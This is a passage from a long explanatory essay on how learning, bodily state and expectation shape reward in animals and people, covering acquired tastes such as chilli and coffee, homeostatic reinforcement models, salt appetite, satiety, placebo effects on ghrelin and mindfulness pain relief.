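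The brainstem passes taste signals up to the insula, the amygdala and the hypothalamus, and all three send signals back down. According to *Taste*, this exchange influences all but the first few milliseconds of the response, so learning elsewhere in the brain could alter an innate reaction. The 1978 result also makes licks and gapes a less certain measure of pleasure, since a rat that has lost its forebrain may lick at sugar without enjoying it.

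### Familiar flavours and sweet ones

The simplest way to acquire a taste is to keep eating the food, which psychologists call mere exposure. This may work by removing an expectation of harm. An animal has reason to be wary of a new food, but less reason after ten harmless meals, so its liking could rise without the food itself giving any more pleasure. This is hard to check outside the laboratory because familiar foods usually also come with sugar, calories or company.

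In 1975, in experiments that Myers describes, Holman separated the effects of sweetness and nutrition on the flavours rats learn to prefer. In one experiment, rats drank an almond-flavoured and a banana-flavoured solution, one with much more saccharin than the other. They later preferred the flavour that had been sweeter, even after Holman removed the extra saccharin. In another, rats came to prefer a flavour more strongly if it was followed by a drink of glucose than by one of saccharin. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so the rats had learned something about nutrition as well as sweetness.

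### Flavours that predict food

Anthony Sclafani, a psychologist at Brooklyn College, found a way to study the effects of nutrition separately from taste. Whenever a rat licked at water with one flavour, such as grape, a pump sent glucose straight into its stomach. When it licked at water with another flavour, such as cherry, the pump sent plain water. Rats trained this way strongly preferred the grape and drank more of it. The preference formed quickly and was slow to disappear.

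Mice can learn to prefer sugar for its calories even if they cannot taste it. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes experiments by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues with mice genetically engineered to lack a working sweet receptor. At first these mice showed no preference between sugar water and plain water. After six days of alternating access to each, they drank significantly more of the sugar water. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, produced no such preference. Sugar also raised dopamine in their nucleus accumbens, a deep forebrain region involved in reward, while sucralose did not. All the mice were short of food and water, so the result may not hold for well-fed animals.

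Drinking more and releasing dopamine are signs of wanting, which can occur without liking, so the experiment doesn't establish the article's conclusion that calories seem to be inherently pleasurable.

In a direct test of liking by Myers and Sclafani, learning appeared to greatly change how much rats liked a flavour. They paired one saccharin-sweetened flavour with glucose in the stomach and another, equally sweet, with water, then filmed the rats' faces. The rats reacted to the glucose-paired flavour as if it tasted better, and the difference was about as large as that between a 3 per cent and a 16 per cent sugar solution.

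Two years later, the researchers repeated the experiment with bitter and sour drinks that rats normally refuse. The rats again developed a very strong preference for whichever drink came with glucose, and drank relatively large amounts of it. But their facial reactions did not change, so the drink apparently still tasted as bad to them as before.

Drug experiments also suggest that the preference depends mainly on wanting. When Sclafani's group gave rats an opioid blocker, which reduces the pleasure of sweet drinks, the rats drank less of both flavours but still preferred the one that had come with nutrients. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor during training prevented the preference from forming, but blocking it later did not remove an existing preference. In a human brain-imaging study by de Araujo and colleagues, the response of the nucleus accumbens to a flavour depended on how much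 blood sugar had risen after that flavour in training, not on how much people said they liked it.

All this fits Dayan's account of taste as a quick guess. A rat that learns to seek out a bitter drink has changed its forecast but kept its innate reaction to bitterness. The sweet flavours are harder to explain this way, because the rat's immediate reaction to them changed too. Dayan would say that the rat had revised its guess, while the gut's response to glucose stayed fixed.

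### Flavours that predict illness

Learning can also turn a pleasant taste into an unpleasant one. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) describes how John Garcia, studying radiation at a US Navy laboratory in the early 1950s, noticed that irradiated rats refused water from plastic bottles but drank it from glass ones. He suspected that the plastic flavored the water and that the rats had linked the taste to radiation sickness. He then gave rats sweet saccharin water during irradiation, and after a single session they avoided saccharin for more than a month.

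Garcia and Robert Koelling then tested which cues rats learn to avoid after illness or shock. Each lick at a spout delivered saccharin and also set off a flashing light and a clicker. Rats made ill by radiation later avoided the sweet taste but kept licking when only the light and clicker were present. Rats that received an electric shock instead did the reverse. In other experiments, rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the drug that made them sick came 75 minutes after the drink. Psychologists at the time believed that animals could link any cue with any consequence, but only if the two came within a few seconds of each other, and several journals rejected the work.

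People learn to dislike foods in much the same way. Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, and they ate less of it when she offered it again. Children who had eaten it were also less likely to go off their normal food, because they developed an aversion to the ice cream instead. Knowing the true cause of the illness doesn't seem to weaken the aversion much. Someone who falls ill after trying a new dish may know that flu was going round and still feel sick at the thought of the dish.

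Taste aversion is better evidence of altered liking than nutrient learning is, since rats gape at a sweet taste that has made them ill. *Taste* reports that when a taste loses its appeal through illness, the sights and smells an animal has learned to associate with it also lose theirs. The altered reaction therefore affects the system that assigns value to other things, as one would expect if r itself had changed.

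The rat may gape only because the taste predicts nausea. That prediction could last even a month, because an animal that refuses to drink never finds out that the drink is now safe. Illness can readily change an animal's response to a taste, while even a very painful shock barely affects it. If this learning changes the reward function, evolution has restricted which experiences can cause the change.

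### Chilli

Chilli is the hardest acquired taste to explain as a forecast, because people come to like a pain signal. Its active ingredient, capsaicin, binds to TRPV1, a receptor that normally responds to heat. The brain then receives the signal for burning, even though the mouth isn't damaged. More than two billion adults enjoy chilli, according to *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013).

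Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied acquired tastes since the 1970s. In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, Rozin and Schiller (1980) combined interviews, observations and taste measurements in Mexico and the United States. They concluded that eating gradually hotter food seems to be enough to make people like chilli. People who liked chilli still felt the burn and enjoyed the burn itself.

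Social learning probably accounts for much of the exposure behind acquired tastes. WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015) reports Rozin's view that a person's taste for chilli depends largely on how much others have pressed or taught them to eat it. In the Mexican village he studied, nearly everyone over five or six liked the burn. The village dogs and pigs ate chilli in leftovers every day but never came to prefer it, and attempts to train laboratory rats to prefer it also failed.

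Chimpanzees did better in an experiment described in Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). Rozin and Keith Kennel had a caretaker offer two chimps increasingly spicy crackers, and both gradually came to prefer them to plain ones. The preference lasted for months and extended to a different spicy cracker. The experiment included only two animals, but it shows that a liking for chilli doesn't require human culture, though a trusted caretaker may have helped.

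A rival explanation is that the mouth becomes less sensitive to chilli. Suppose that everyone, from birth, enjoys a mild tingle of 3 out of 10 and dislikes anything above 5. A newcomer feels a certain sauce as a 7 and hates it. If months of eating chilli dull the receptors until the same sauce feels like a 3, the newcomer will start to enjoy it because the input to the reward function has changed, even though the function itself has not.

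Receptors lose sensitivity. *Integrating TRPV1 Receptor Function with Capsaicin Psychophysics* explains that capsaicin applied repeatedly to the mouth at first burns more each time, but after a break of about 15 minutes the next dose burns less. In *Inducible desensitization to capsaicin with repeated low-dose exposure in human volunteers* (2024), Nolden, Lenart and colleagues had people rinse their mouths with capsaicin about 28 times over two weeks. The burn weakened, while sugar, menthol and a bitter compound tasted as strong as before. TRPV1 gene activity in small tissue samples from the tongue did not predict whose burn had weakened, so the mechanism remains unclear. Heavy chilli eaters consistently report less burn than people who seldom eat chilli, according to the same paper.

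Rozin accepts that eating chilli can numb the mouth to its burn, but thinks this cannot explain why people come to like it. Scientific American's *On Capsaicin* reports evidence from 1980 that Mexicans, who ate chilli several times a day, tolerated more of it than Americans, who ate it a few times a week, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tolerance also did not increase with age. When the snack company Frito-Lay sold Mexicans corn chips with the flavour of chilli but no capsaicin, the product failed, although people whose mouths had merely grown numb should not have missed the burn.

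The strongest evidence that desensitisation doesn't fully explain the taste for chilli is how much burn people want. If it did, chilli eaters would choose a sauce that felt mild to them. When Rozin and colleagues surveyed American adults online, 43 per cent agreed that their favourite burn was about the highest they could stand, as did 67 per cent of those who had already said they liked the burn. Fewer than 60 people answered each question, but the earlier study found the same thing by having people taste hotter and hotter crackers. Desensitisation probably helps people to tolerate stronger sauces, but it doesn't explain why they want to be near their limit.

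Rozin calls his explanation benign masochism. He proposes that the body reacts to the burn of spicy food as if it were a threat, the person knows it isn't, and noticing this mismatch is pleasurable. About a quarter of the people surveyed said they liked how spicy food made their eyes water or made them sweat, which are defensive reactions that aren't otherwise pleasant. Roller coasters and sad films may appeal in a similar way. As far as Rozin knows, nobody enjoys nausea, perhaps because people can never be quite sure it is harmless.

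If he is right, the burn itself may never become pleasant. It could keep producing the same negative signal, with a positive one added whenever the person feels safe. The reward function would be unchanged but would have a new input, the knowledge that no harm is being done. If so, a chilli lover who woke at night with an unexplained burning in the mouth would be frightened and not delighted. Another test would be to pair an unfamiliar flavour with capsaicin and see whether chilli lovers later preferred it without the burn.

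### Hot sauce in the scanner

Brain imaging might show whether chilli lovers receive a weaker pain signal or respond differently to the same one. For *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses* (2024), Luo, Lohrenz and colleagues scanned 47 people while a pump squirted water or one of two hot sauces into their mouths. The sauces contained about 3 and 10 parts per million of capsaicin. Throughout, the participants used two sliding scales to rate how hot their mouth felt and how much they liked the flavour. Liking rose with heat for 24 of them and fell for 22. The researchers left out the one person who showed neither pattern.

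Each person went through two runs of 30 test squirts, with rinses between them. In the first run, the same picture of two grey peppers came before every squirt, so people couldn't tell from it what they would taste. In the second, the colours of the peppers showed whether strong sauce, weak sauce or water was coming.

With the coloured peppers, people who liked spice rated the weak sauce as less hot than before, and a brain pattern associated with pleasure responded more to it than to water. Their heat ratings for the strong sauce did not change significantly. People who disliked spice found the sauces just as hot but liked them less. Their average liking for the strong sauce, measured in standard deviations from each person's mean, fell from −0.71 to −1.03. Their score on the Neurologic Pain Signature from the placebo studies averaged 47 for strong sauce, 35 for weak sauce and 6 for water.

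Dread seemed to make hot sauce hurt more, and pleasant anticipation seemed to make it milder, but the differences between the two groups were not significant (P = 0.66 for heat and 0.19 for liking), and Luo and colleagues warn against reading the results as a contrast between them. The coloured peppers also always came second, after 20 squirts of capsaicin, so desensitisation or fatigue may explain some of the change. When the peppers were grey, hot sauce did not reliably raise the pain signature above its level for water, even in people who hated it, so the signature may be poor at detecting a burning mouth.

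The study also cannot rule out that chilli lovers have less sensitive mouths. The two groups gave similar heat ratings in the first run, but the researchers had rescaled each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, which would hide a general difference in sensitivity. Luo told Popular Science's *Spicy foods* that expectation changes the brain's response and not the signal from the receptors. This is plausible, but nobody recorded from the receptors. His claim also concerns how a cue affects people whose tastes have already formed. To see how a taste forms, researchers would have to scan the same people before and after they learned to like chilli.

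### How far salty and sweet can move

Salt and sugar, which each have a basic taste, allow a simpler test than chilli and coffee. Researchers can change how much salt or sugar people eat and see whether the level they like best changes too.

Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman reported in 1982 that young adults who ate a low-sodium diet for five months came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers. This everyday preference changed gradually, unlike the sudden craving that follows a dangerous loss of sodium. They could have come to prefer less salt because the same amount tasted stronger, which would be an input change, or because the intensity of salty taste they liked best changed.

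Public health agencies have assumed that sweetness works the same way. *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, published by Čad, Mars and colleagues in late 2025, tested this assumption with 180 Dutch adults. For six months the researchers supplied about half of each person's food and varied how much of it was sweet, whether from sugar, fruit, dairy or artificial sweeteners. They advertised a study of food colour, taste and texture to hide the real purpose, which only 9 per cent of participants guessed.

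| Group | Sweet share of food supplied | Sweet share of energy eaten | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 14.3% | −6.1 points |
| Regular | 35% | 20.7% | About 0 |
| High | 80% | 27.0% | +3.9 points |

The participants rated six foods, including lemonade, custard and cake, each at five levels of sweetness. After six months, the three groups did not differ in how their liking had changed (P = 0.56) or in how sweet the foods tasted (P = 0.99). They also chose similar amounts of sweet food from a breakfast buffet. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* explains that the researchers secretly weighed what they took. After the trial ended, everyone gradually returned to their old diet.

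The nutritionist Marion Nestle listed the trial as industry-funded in *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026). The more serious limitation is that people bought the other half of their food themselves, so their diets differed much less than the researchers had planned, as the table shows. Sweet foods provide about 28 per cent of the energy in the ordinary Dutch diet, so the "high" group was eating roughly a normal amount. The trial is good evidence that modest changes in sweetness don't affect how much people like sweet tastes, but it provides little evidence about extreme changes.

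Other trials had similar results. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports that cutting sweet foods for three to six months has not reduced adults' preference for sweetness. In one trial, described in *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception*, researchers asked people to eat 40 per cent less sugar for three months. By contrast, a day of mostly sweet food tends to make people want something savoury, much as a full stomach makes food less appealing.

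The results for salt and sweetness do seem to differ, though no trial has changed the two by equal amounts in the same people. The liking for sweetness is the best candidate so far for a part of the reward function that ordinary experience doesn't change. This applies only to sweetness in general, since one bout of sickness can make someone dislike a particular sweet drink.

### Do coffee drinkers like bitterness?

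Coffee is bitter, and bitterness is one of the few things newborns dislike. A person who comes to love black coffee might have stopped minding bitterness, or might have learned to like one bitter flavour that has reliably come with caffeine, warmth and, at first, sugar.

Coffee drinkers seem to learn to like the flavour of coffee rather than bitterness in general. Rozin and colleagues asked 390 Americans how much they liked 29 experiences that most people at first find unpleasant, including unsweetened coffee and bitter foods. The ratings for these two had a correlation of only 0.37, so a liking for one accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the other. Rozin also notes, in the lecture slides *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, that people accept the flavour of coffee in a hot drink or in ice cream but not in savoury food.

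People can still want a learned flavour for itself, not only as a sign of the drug to come. The same slides summarise an experiment by Michener and Rozin on chocolate, another bitter food with mild stimulants. People with a craving for chocolate swallowed capsules or ate a bar, then rated the craving again on a 100-point scale. Cocoa capsules, which contain the stimulants without the flavour, reduced it by 16 points, no better than the 19 points for starch capsules. White chocolate, which has the fat and sugar but not the cocoa flavour, reduced it by 42, and adding a cocoa capsule brought this only to 43. Milk chocolate reduced it by 62. People evidently craved the taste of chocolate in the mouth, since the chemicals without the taste did little to reduce the craving.

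None of this shows how the bitterness of coffee feels to someone who drinks it every day. If Myers had measured only how much his rats drank, they would have seemed to like the bitterness of the drinks he trained them on. To test whether people's response to bitterness itself changes, an experimenter could give coffee drinkers and non-drinkers a plain bitter solution with no smell of coffee, without telling them what it was, and film their faces. If the coffee drinkers grimaced as much as the non-drinkers, their innate response to bitterness would have survived years of drinking coffee.

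## Hunger and the appetite for salt

A taste for chilli takes months to acquire, but a large meal makes food less appealing within the hour, and the appeal returns by evening without any practice. Such short-term changes in appetite are state changes, which a fixed reward function allows. It is harder to tell whether learning changes what the function depends on, such as the body's target level or the signals of a shortage.

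### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out a rule of this kind. It builds on homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, and the animal's drive, D, measures how far its present state is from the set points. The reward from eating, drinking or warming up is the resulting fall in drive:

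r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here h is the level before a meal and k is the amount that the meal adds. Suppose that energy is the only need, its set point is 10, and drive is the squared distance from that point, so D(h) = (10 − h)². For an animal at level 4, a meal worth 3 units cuts drive from 36 to 9, which gives a reward of 27. At level 8, the same meal overshoots the set point and cuts drive only from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. At level 10, it raises drive from 0 to 9, so the reward is −9 and the food is unpleasant. The reward differs only because the animal's starting level differs, with no learning and no change in the formula.

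The full model combines several needs by raising each shortfall to a power, adding the results and taking a root. With a fourth power and a square root, the example gives the same result for an animal with no other need. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the reward from the same meal falls from 27 to about 14. Real needs also compete in this way. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

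A rule that rewards relief might seem to encourage an animal to starve itself in order to enjoy the next meal. In the example, drifting from 10 down to 4 costs 36 and eating back up to 10 earns 36, so the round trip gains nothing. Animals also discount, which means that they give less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay cuts a reward by a tenth, 36 earned one step later is worth only 32.4, and the trip makes a loss. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. (Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives artificial agents a reward of the same squared form.)

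As in Dayan's account, the animal estimates a food's benefit before digesting it, so the model calculates reward from an estimate of k based on taste, smell and texture. Keramati and Gutkin support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters disconnected the green key and offered a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth for pecking the yellow key soon switched to it, but animals that got the same amount directly in the stomach did not, even though water satisfied thirst equally well by either route. The reward therefore came from the feel of water in the mouth rather than from the water's effect on the bodily state.

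Learning can alter the estimate, and a wrong estimate gives a wrong reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. That would be an input change, since the formula stays the same. But the model is probably incomplete. Sclafani's rats came to prefer a flavour because it was paired with glucose pumped into their stomachs, so the gut must supply some teaching signal.

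### If the set point can be learned

The example changes a good deal if experience moves the set point from 10 to 12.

| Level before the meal | Reward with set point 10 | Reward with set point 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 39 |
| 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | −9 | 3 |

The animal that was full at level 10 is now slightly hungry, and it enjoys food that it would have disliked before. Anyone who measured only its level and its reward would conclude that the reward function had changed. Strictly, only the animal's state has changed, because the formula still rewards a fall in drive. But a movable set point creates a danger that a fixed one does not. If an animal at level 4 could learn to lower its set point to 4, it would reduce its drive from 36 to 0 without eating, and a rule that rewarded every fall in drive would give it 36 units of reward while it starved.

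Keramati and Gutkin treat set points as tuned by evolution. According to a rival theory, allostasis, the body shifts its set points when it anticipates a need. The same evidence can often fit both theories. In one experiment, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave only the cue, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

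The animals had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. On the allostatic account, the cue raised their target temperature. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the target stays fixed, and the agent learns to produce heat because this keeps its temperature closer to the target over the following day. Asking people whether warmth felt pleasant as soon as such a cue appeared could help distinguish the accounts. Warmth would feel pleasant at once if the cue raised the target, but only after they had begun to cool if the target was fixed.

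### A cue for salt

Salt allows a cleaner test, because laboratory rats eat plenty of sodium and have almost never been short of it. An experimenter can therefore put them into a bodily state about which they have learned nothing. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, did this with 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who wrote with Berridge about addiction.)

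Each rat had a small tube that delivered solutions into its mouth. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a tone, a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater followed. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came with a different sound and was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by no solution. The rats received the solutions without having to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. They also gaped when they tasted the salt solution.

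The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again but delivered no solutions. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever. More than 80 per cent of them also made the licking movements that indicate liking while the salt lever was out.

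The rats did not taste the strong salt again until later that day. They then made 40 times as many licking reactions to it as on any earlier day, and their disgust reactions fell by more than half.

The lever became attractive before the rats had tasted the salt and found it good. A single stored value for the lever can't explain this, because that value was negative after training, and the usual learning rule could raise it only step by step, after outcomes that were better than expected. The brain must have stored what the lever predicted, a salty taste, and then worked out how good that taste would be in the rat's present state.

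Keramati and Gutkin's formula has this structure. With a sodium set point of 10, three units of salt are worth −9 to a rat at level 10 and 27 to a rat at level 4, even if the rat has never been at level 4 before. Robinson and Berridge instead use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds a term for bodily state to the learned value of a cue:

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

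Here r is the learned reward and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The factor κ is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained, so log κ is zero and the learned value is unchanged. Salt hunger increases κ. If the learned value is −2 and log κ is 5, the cue's value becomes 3. This term cannot fully explain the rats' behavior, because by itself it would also have made the other two levers more attractive. The rats' brains must have matched the need for salt to the one lever that predicted salt.

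After several days of free access to salt water, the rats found the salt lever much less attractive. This reversal is weaker evidence than the original change, because it was only partial and the rats had been drinking a milder salt solution in the meantime. The brain also does not always recalculate value. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge describe, rats had to remember which action produced salt. When they were short of sodium, they did not favour that action until they had tasted the salt again. A distinctive cue seems to evoke the taste and prompt a new calculation, while some decisions about actions still rely on stored values.

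It is not clear how much dopamine contributes. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and sodium depletion together produced much more activity in the nucleus accumbens than depletion alone. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the homeostatic model to dopamine responses to salt. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite, even though how midbrain dopamine neurons responded to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance.

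The salt experiment supports the immutable reward assumption. The rats had never learned that salt is good when sodium is low, so the rule that makes it good must already have been in place. Only their bodily state changed overnight. The experiment does not show that learning can never alter the rule.

### Full of one food

Pleasure in people depends on need in the same way. The physiologist Michel Cabanac named this dependence alliesthesia in 1971. In his experiments, overheated people enjoyed dipping a hand into cool water that chilled people found unpleasant. Fasting people enjoyed a sugar solution but came to dislike it after swallowing enough glucose.

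A single level of energy cannot explain everything that happens during a meal, however. Someone who no longer wants chicken may still enjoy a banana, although both contain calories. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls discovered this effect, called sensory-specific satiety, while recording from single neurons in monkeys. *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation* (Rolls, Zhang and Feng, 2025) reviews the evidence and proposes a mechanism.

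After a monkey had drunk its fill of glucose, a neuron in its orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that represents how rewarding things are, responded less to glucose but as strongly as before to blackcurrant juice. Neurons in the taste cortex, which sends signals to the orbitofrontal cortex, kept responding to a food even when the monkey was full of it. Brain scans of people fit this division, since activity in the taste cortex follows how strong a taste is and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex follows how pleasant it is. The loss of pleasure does not require eating, since people who smelled a food for about as long as a meal lasts found the smell less pleasant afterwards, though no less strong.

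Rolls and colleagues propose that continued use gradually weakens the connections between taste neurons and reward neurons, perhaps by using up the chemical that carries the signal. Each food activates its own set of these connections. Rolls and colleagues reached this explanation by ruling out changes in the neurons themselves. The reward neurons still respond to other foods, so simple fatigue cannot be the cause, and the taste neurons cannot be responsible because their activity does not fall. A simulation of spiking neurons was built to estimate how slowly the connections would have to weaken. The evidence is indirect because the recordings measured the neurons' firing, not the strength of their connections.

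If the proposal is correct, an unchanged taste signal produces less reward. This is better described as a change of state than as a change in the reward function, because the appeal of chicken returns by itself and the weakened connections act as a temporary record of what the animal has just eaten. The difference is mainly one of duration, since the animal would have a new reward function if learning weakened the same connections permanently.

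Rolls and colleagues warn that rodents are a poor guide to this system in people, because satiety affects earlier stages of sensory processing in rodents than in people. The same caution applies to the brain mechanism behind the salt result. They also note that the weakening of these connections cannot end a meal by itself. The animal also needs signals from a stretched stomach and from food in the intestine.

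### Neurons that fall silent at the sight of food

Much of an animal's hunger depends on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate bodily needs. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional view that these neurons respond to gradual changes in hormones. When an animal goes without food, ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, rises in its blood, and another hormone, leptin, falls. These changes activate the AgRP neurons, which make the animal look for food and eat until its hormones return to their earlier levels. Animals eat intensely when researchers switch these neurons on and stop eating when they are switched off.

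On this view, the activity of AgRP neurons would be a good physical counterpart of drive in Keramati and Gutkin's model. According to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, however, recordings show that the neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet throughout the meal. If hunger were just their activity at each moment, the animal would have no reason to start eating. The paper's explanation is that the neurons release NPY, a chemical messenger whose effects continue to drive eating after the neurons have gone quiet.

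The early silence acts as a prediction that the animal is about to eat. Learning presumably contributes to it, since an animal has to find out what food looks like. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* explains that the neurons stay quiet only if signals from the gut confirm the meal.

Because of this check, false expectations mislead people less easily about hunger than about pain. The sight of food can quiet the hunger neurons for a while, but it cannot supply the later signals from the gut. Expecting pain relief, however, can itself reduce pain, which partly confirms the expectation.

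### Hunger at habitual mealtimes

Learning can also produce hunger when the body doesn't need food. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* notes that animals that don't need energy will still eat in situations they previously experienced while hungry. Situations that signal something unpleasant can suppress eating in an animal that does need food.

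Mealtimes seem to work as cues of this kind. *Expectation shapes hunger and craving* (Al-Awan, Prinea and Skvortsova, 2026) cites a review which found that levels of ghrelin and insulin respond to habitual mealtimes and even to imagining food. Someone who always eats lunch at noon may therefore get hungry at noon even after a late breakfast. If so, experience has produced a state change that makes lunch more rewarding. The change is also useful because it prepares the body for food that usually arrives. But a rise in ghrelin can occur without a feeling of hunger, and vice versa.

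### The milkshake study

Crum, Corbin and colleagues (2011), in *Mind Over Milkshakes*, tested whether a belief about food could alter ghrelin. They recruited 53 people and analysed the 46 who completed the study. Each person came in twice, a week apart, after an overnight fast, and drank the same 380-calorie milkshake. On one visit the label described an "indulgent" shake of 620 calories, and on the other a "sensible" shake of 140. The researchers took blood at the start of each visit, again after the participants had studied the label, and a third time after they had drunk the shake.

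Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake, as it would after a larger meal (P = 0.02). It also seemed to rise more while people looked at that label, but this difference was not significant (P = 0.34). The label did not affect how hungry people said they were or how good they found the taste. In *Commentary on Crum, Corbin, Brownell, and Salovey (2011)*, Tomiyama and Mann (2011) found the hunger result puzzling, because a fall in a hunger hormone ought to reduce hunger, and expectations had changed hunger ratings in other studies. Timing may explain part of it, since Crum and colleagues asked about hunger ten minutes before each blood sample.

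A close adaptation of the study did not find the hormone effect. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2022) recruited 50 people and gave them a 380-calorie breakfast of granola and yoghurt, labelled as either 500 or 250 calories. In the 38 people with complete ghrelin results, the label made no significant difference to ghrelin (P = 0.55), which fell slightly less after the breakfast labelled 500 calories. This does not refute the original result, because the uncertainty was wide enough to include a moderate effect in the expected direction, and the two labels differed by 250 calories, compared with 480 for the milkshakes. People reported that their fullness rose 7 points more on a 100-point scale after the breakfast labelled 500 calories (P = 0.03), but this was the only significant result among 15 comparisons of appetite.

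Hoffmann, Lanz and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Placebo Interventions on Subjective and Objective Markers of Appetite*, used dummy capsules instead of labels. They divided 90 people into three groups and suggested to one that the capsule would make them feel full, to another that it would increase their appetite, and to the third that it would do nothing.

| Study and suggestion | Ghrelin | Reported appetite |
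|---|---|---|
| Crum and colleagues, "indulgent" milkshake | Fell more steeply | No change |
| Watson and colleagues, "indulgent" breakfast | No change | Slightly fuller |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, capsule for fullness | No change | Less hungry, fuller |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, capsule for appetite | Higher in women only | No change |

Ghrelin and reported appetite did not change together in any of these comparisons. A belief may sometimes alter ghrelin, but the evidence is thin, particularly because Hoffmann and colleagues had only 15 women in each group. Even so, beliefs do not appear to reduce hunger through ghrelin. *Satiety-enhancing placebo intervention decreases selective attention to food cues* reaches the same conclusion about placebos meant to make people feel fuller.

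The reports of hunger could reflect little more than a wish to give the expected answer. Al-Awan and colleagues gave 126 people a weak electrical stimulus behind the ear and told some of them it was a treatment that increases hunger. On a 100-point scale, the reported hunger of those people rose about 10 points more than that of controls. Yet they did not find pictures of food more desirable, and their choices between natural and ultra-processed food did not change.

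Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond what people report. *Satiety-enhancing placebo intervention decreases selective attention to food cues* cites a study in which people who expected to feel fuller ate fewer calories at later meals that day, with no effect on their ghrelin levels. The expectation may have made them less hungry, or it may have changed how much food they thought they needed, and calorie intake alone doesn't show which.

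## Meditation, pain and self-induced pleasure

Placebo creams, food labels and dummy capsules change what people believe about a treatment or a meal. Meditators try to change how they respond to a sensation as they feel it. Many say that practice makes pain less bad, and some say they can produce intense pleasure at will, without food, drugs or company. Researchers have tested the claim about pain in randomised trials with placebo groups, but the evidence for the claim about pleasure is mostly personal accounts and a few brain scans.

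### Learning to leave pain alone

In most of the pain experiments, people learn mindfulness meditation, which means attending to sensations without judging them. In *Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms Than Placebo and Sham*, Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues (2015) taught it to beginners in four 20-minute sessions. On the first day people attended to the breath at the tip of the nose, and on the second they followed it into the chest and abdomen. Whenever a thought or feeling distracted them, they were to notice it without reacting and return to the breath. Their teachers described sensations and emotions as fleeting events that needed no further interpretation. Nobody meditated during painful heat until the final test, so people had no chance to learn to associate meditating with milder heat.

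The study had 75 participants and three comparison groups. One group received petroleum jelly that the researchers said was a new form of the anaesthetic lidocaine. To make this convincing, the researchers secretly turned down the heat after each application. The second group, given sham meditation, believed they were learning mindfulness, but their teacher only told them every few minutes to take a deep breath. The third group listened to an audiobook.

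In the final test, a probe repeatedly heated each person's calf to 49°C before and during meditation or its substitute. People rated the pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately. The researchers explained the difference by comparing pain to the sound of a radio. Intensity is like the volume, while unpleasantness also depends on other things that affect the listener.

| Group | Change in intensity | Change in unpleasantness |
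|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | −27% | −44% |
| Placebo cream | −11% | −13% |
| Sham meditation | −8% | −27% |
| Audiobook | +14% | +18% |

Mindfulness reduced both ratings significantly more than the cream or the sham did. The comparison with the sham is more informative because both groups thought they were meditating. Both also breathed much more slowly, from about 17 breaths a minute to 9 in the mindfulness group and 11 in the sham group. Slow breathing and the belief that one is meditating therefore seem to explain only part of the relief. Each group had at most 20 people, so the percentages are rough.

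The relief may also depend on people knowing they are supposed to use meditation against pain. In a randomised trial reported in *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation* (Esch, Winkler and colleagues, 2017), the trainers avoided mentioning pain, and the training did not raise pain tolerance.

### Does the relief need opioids?

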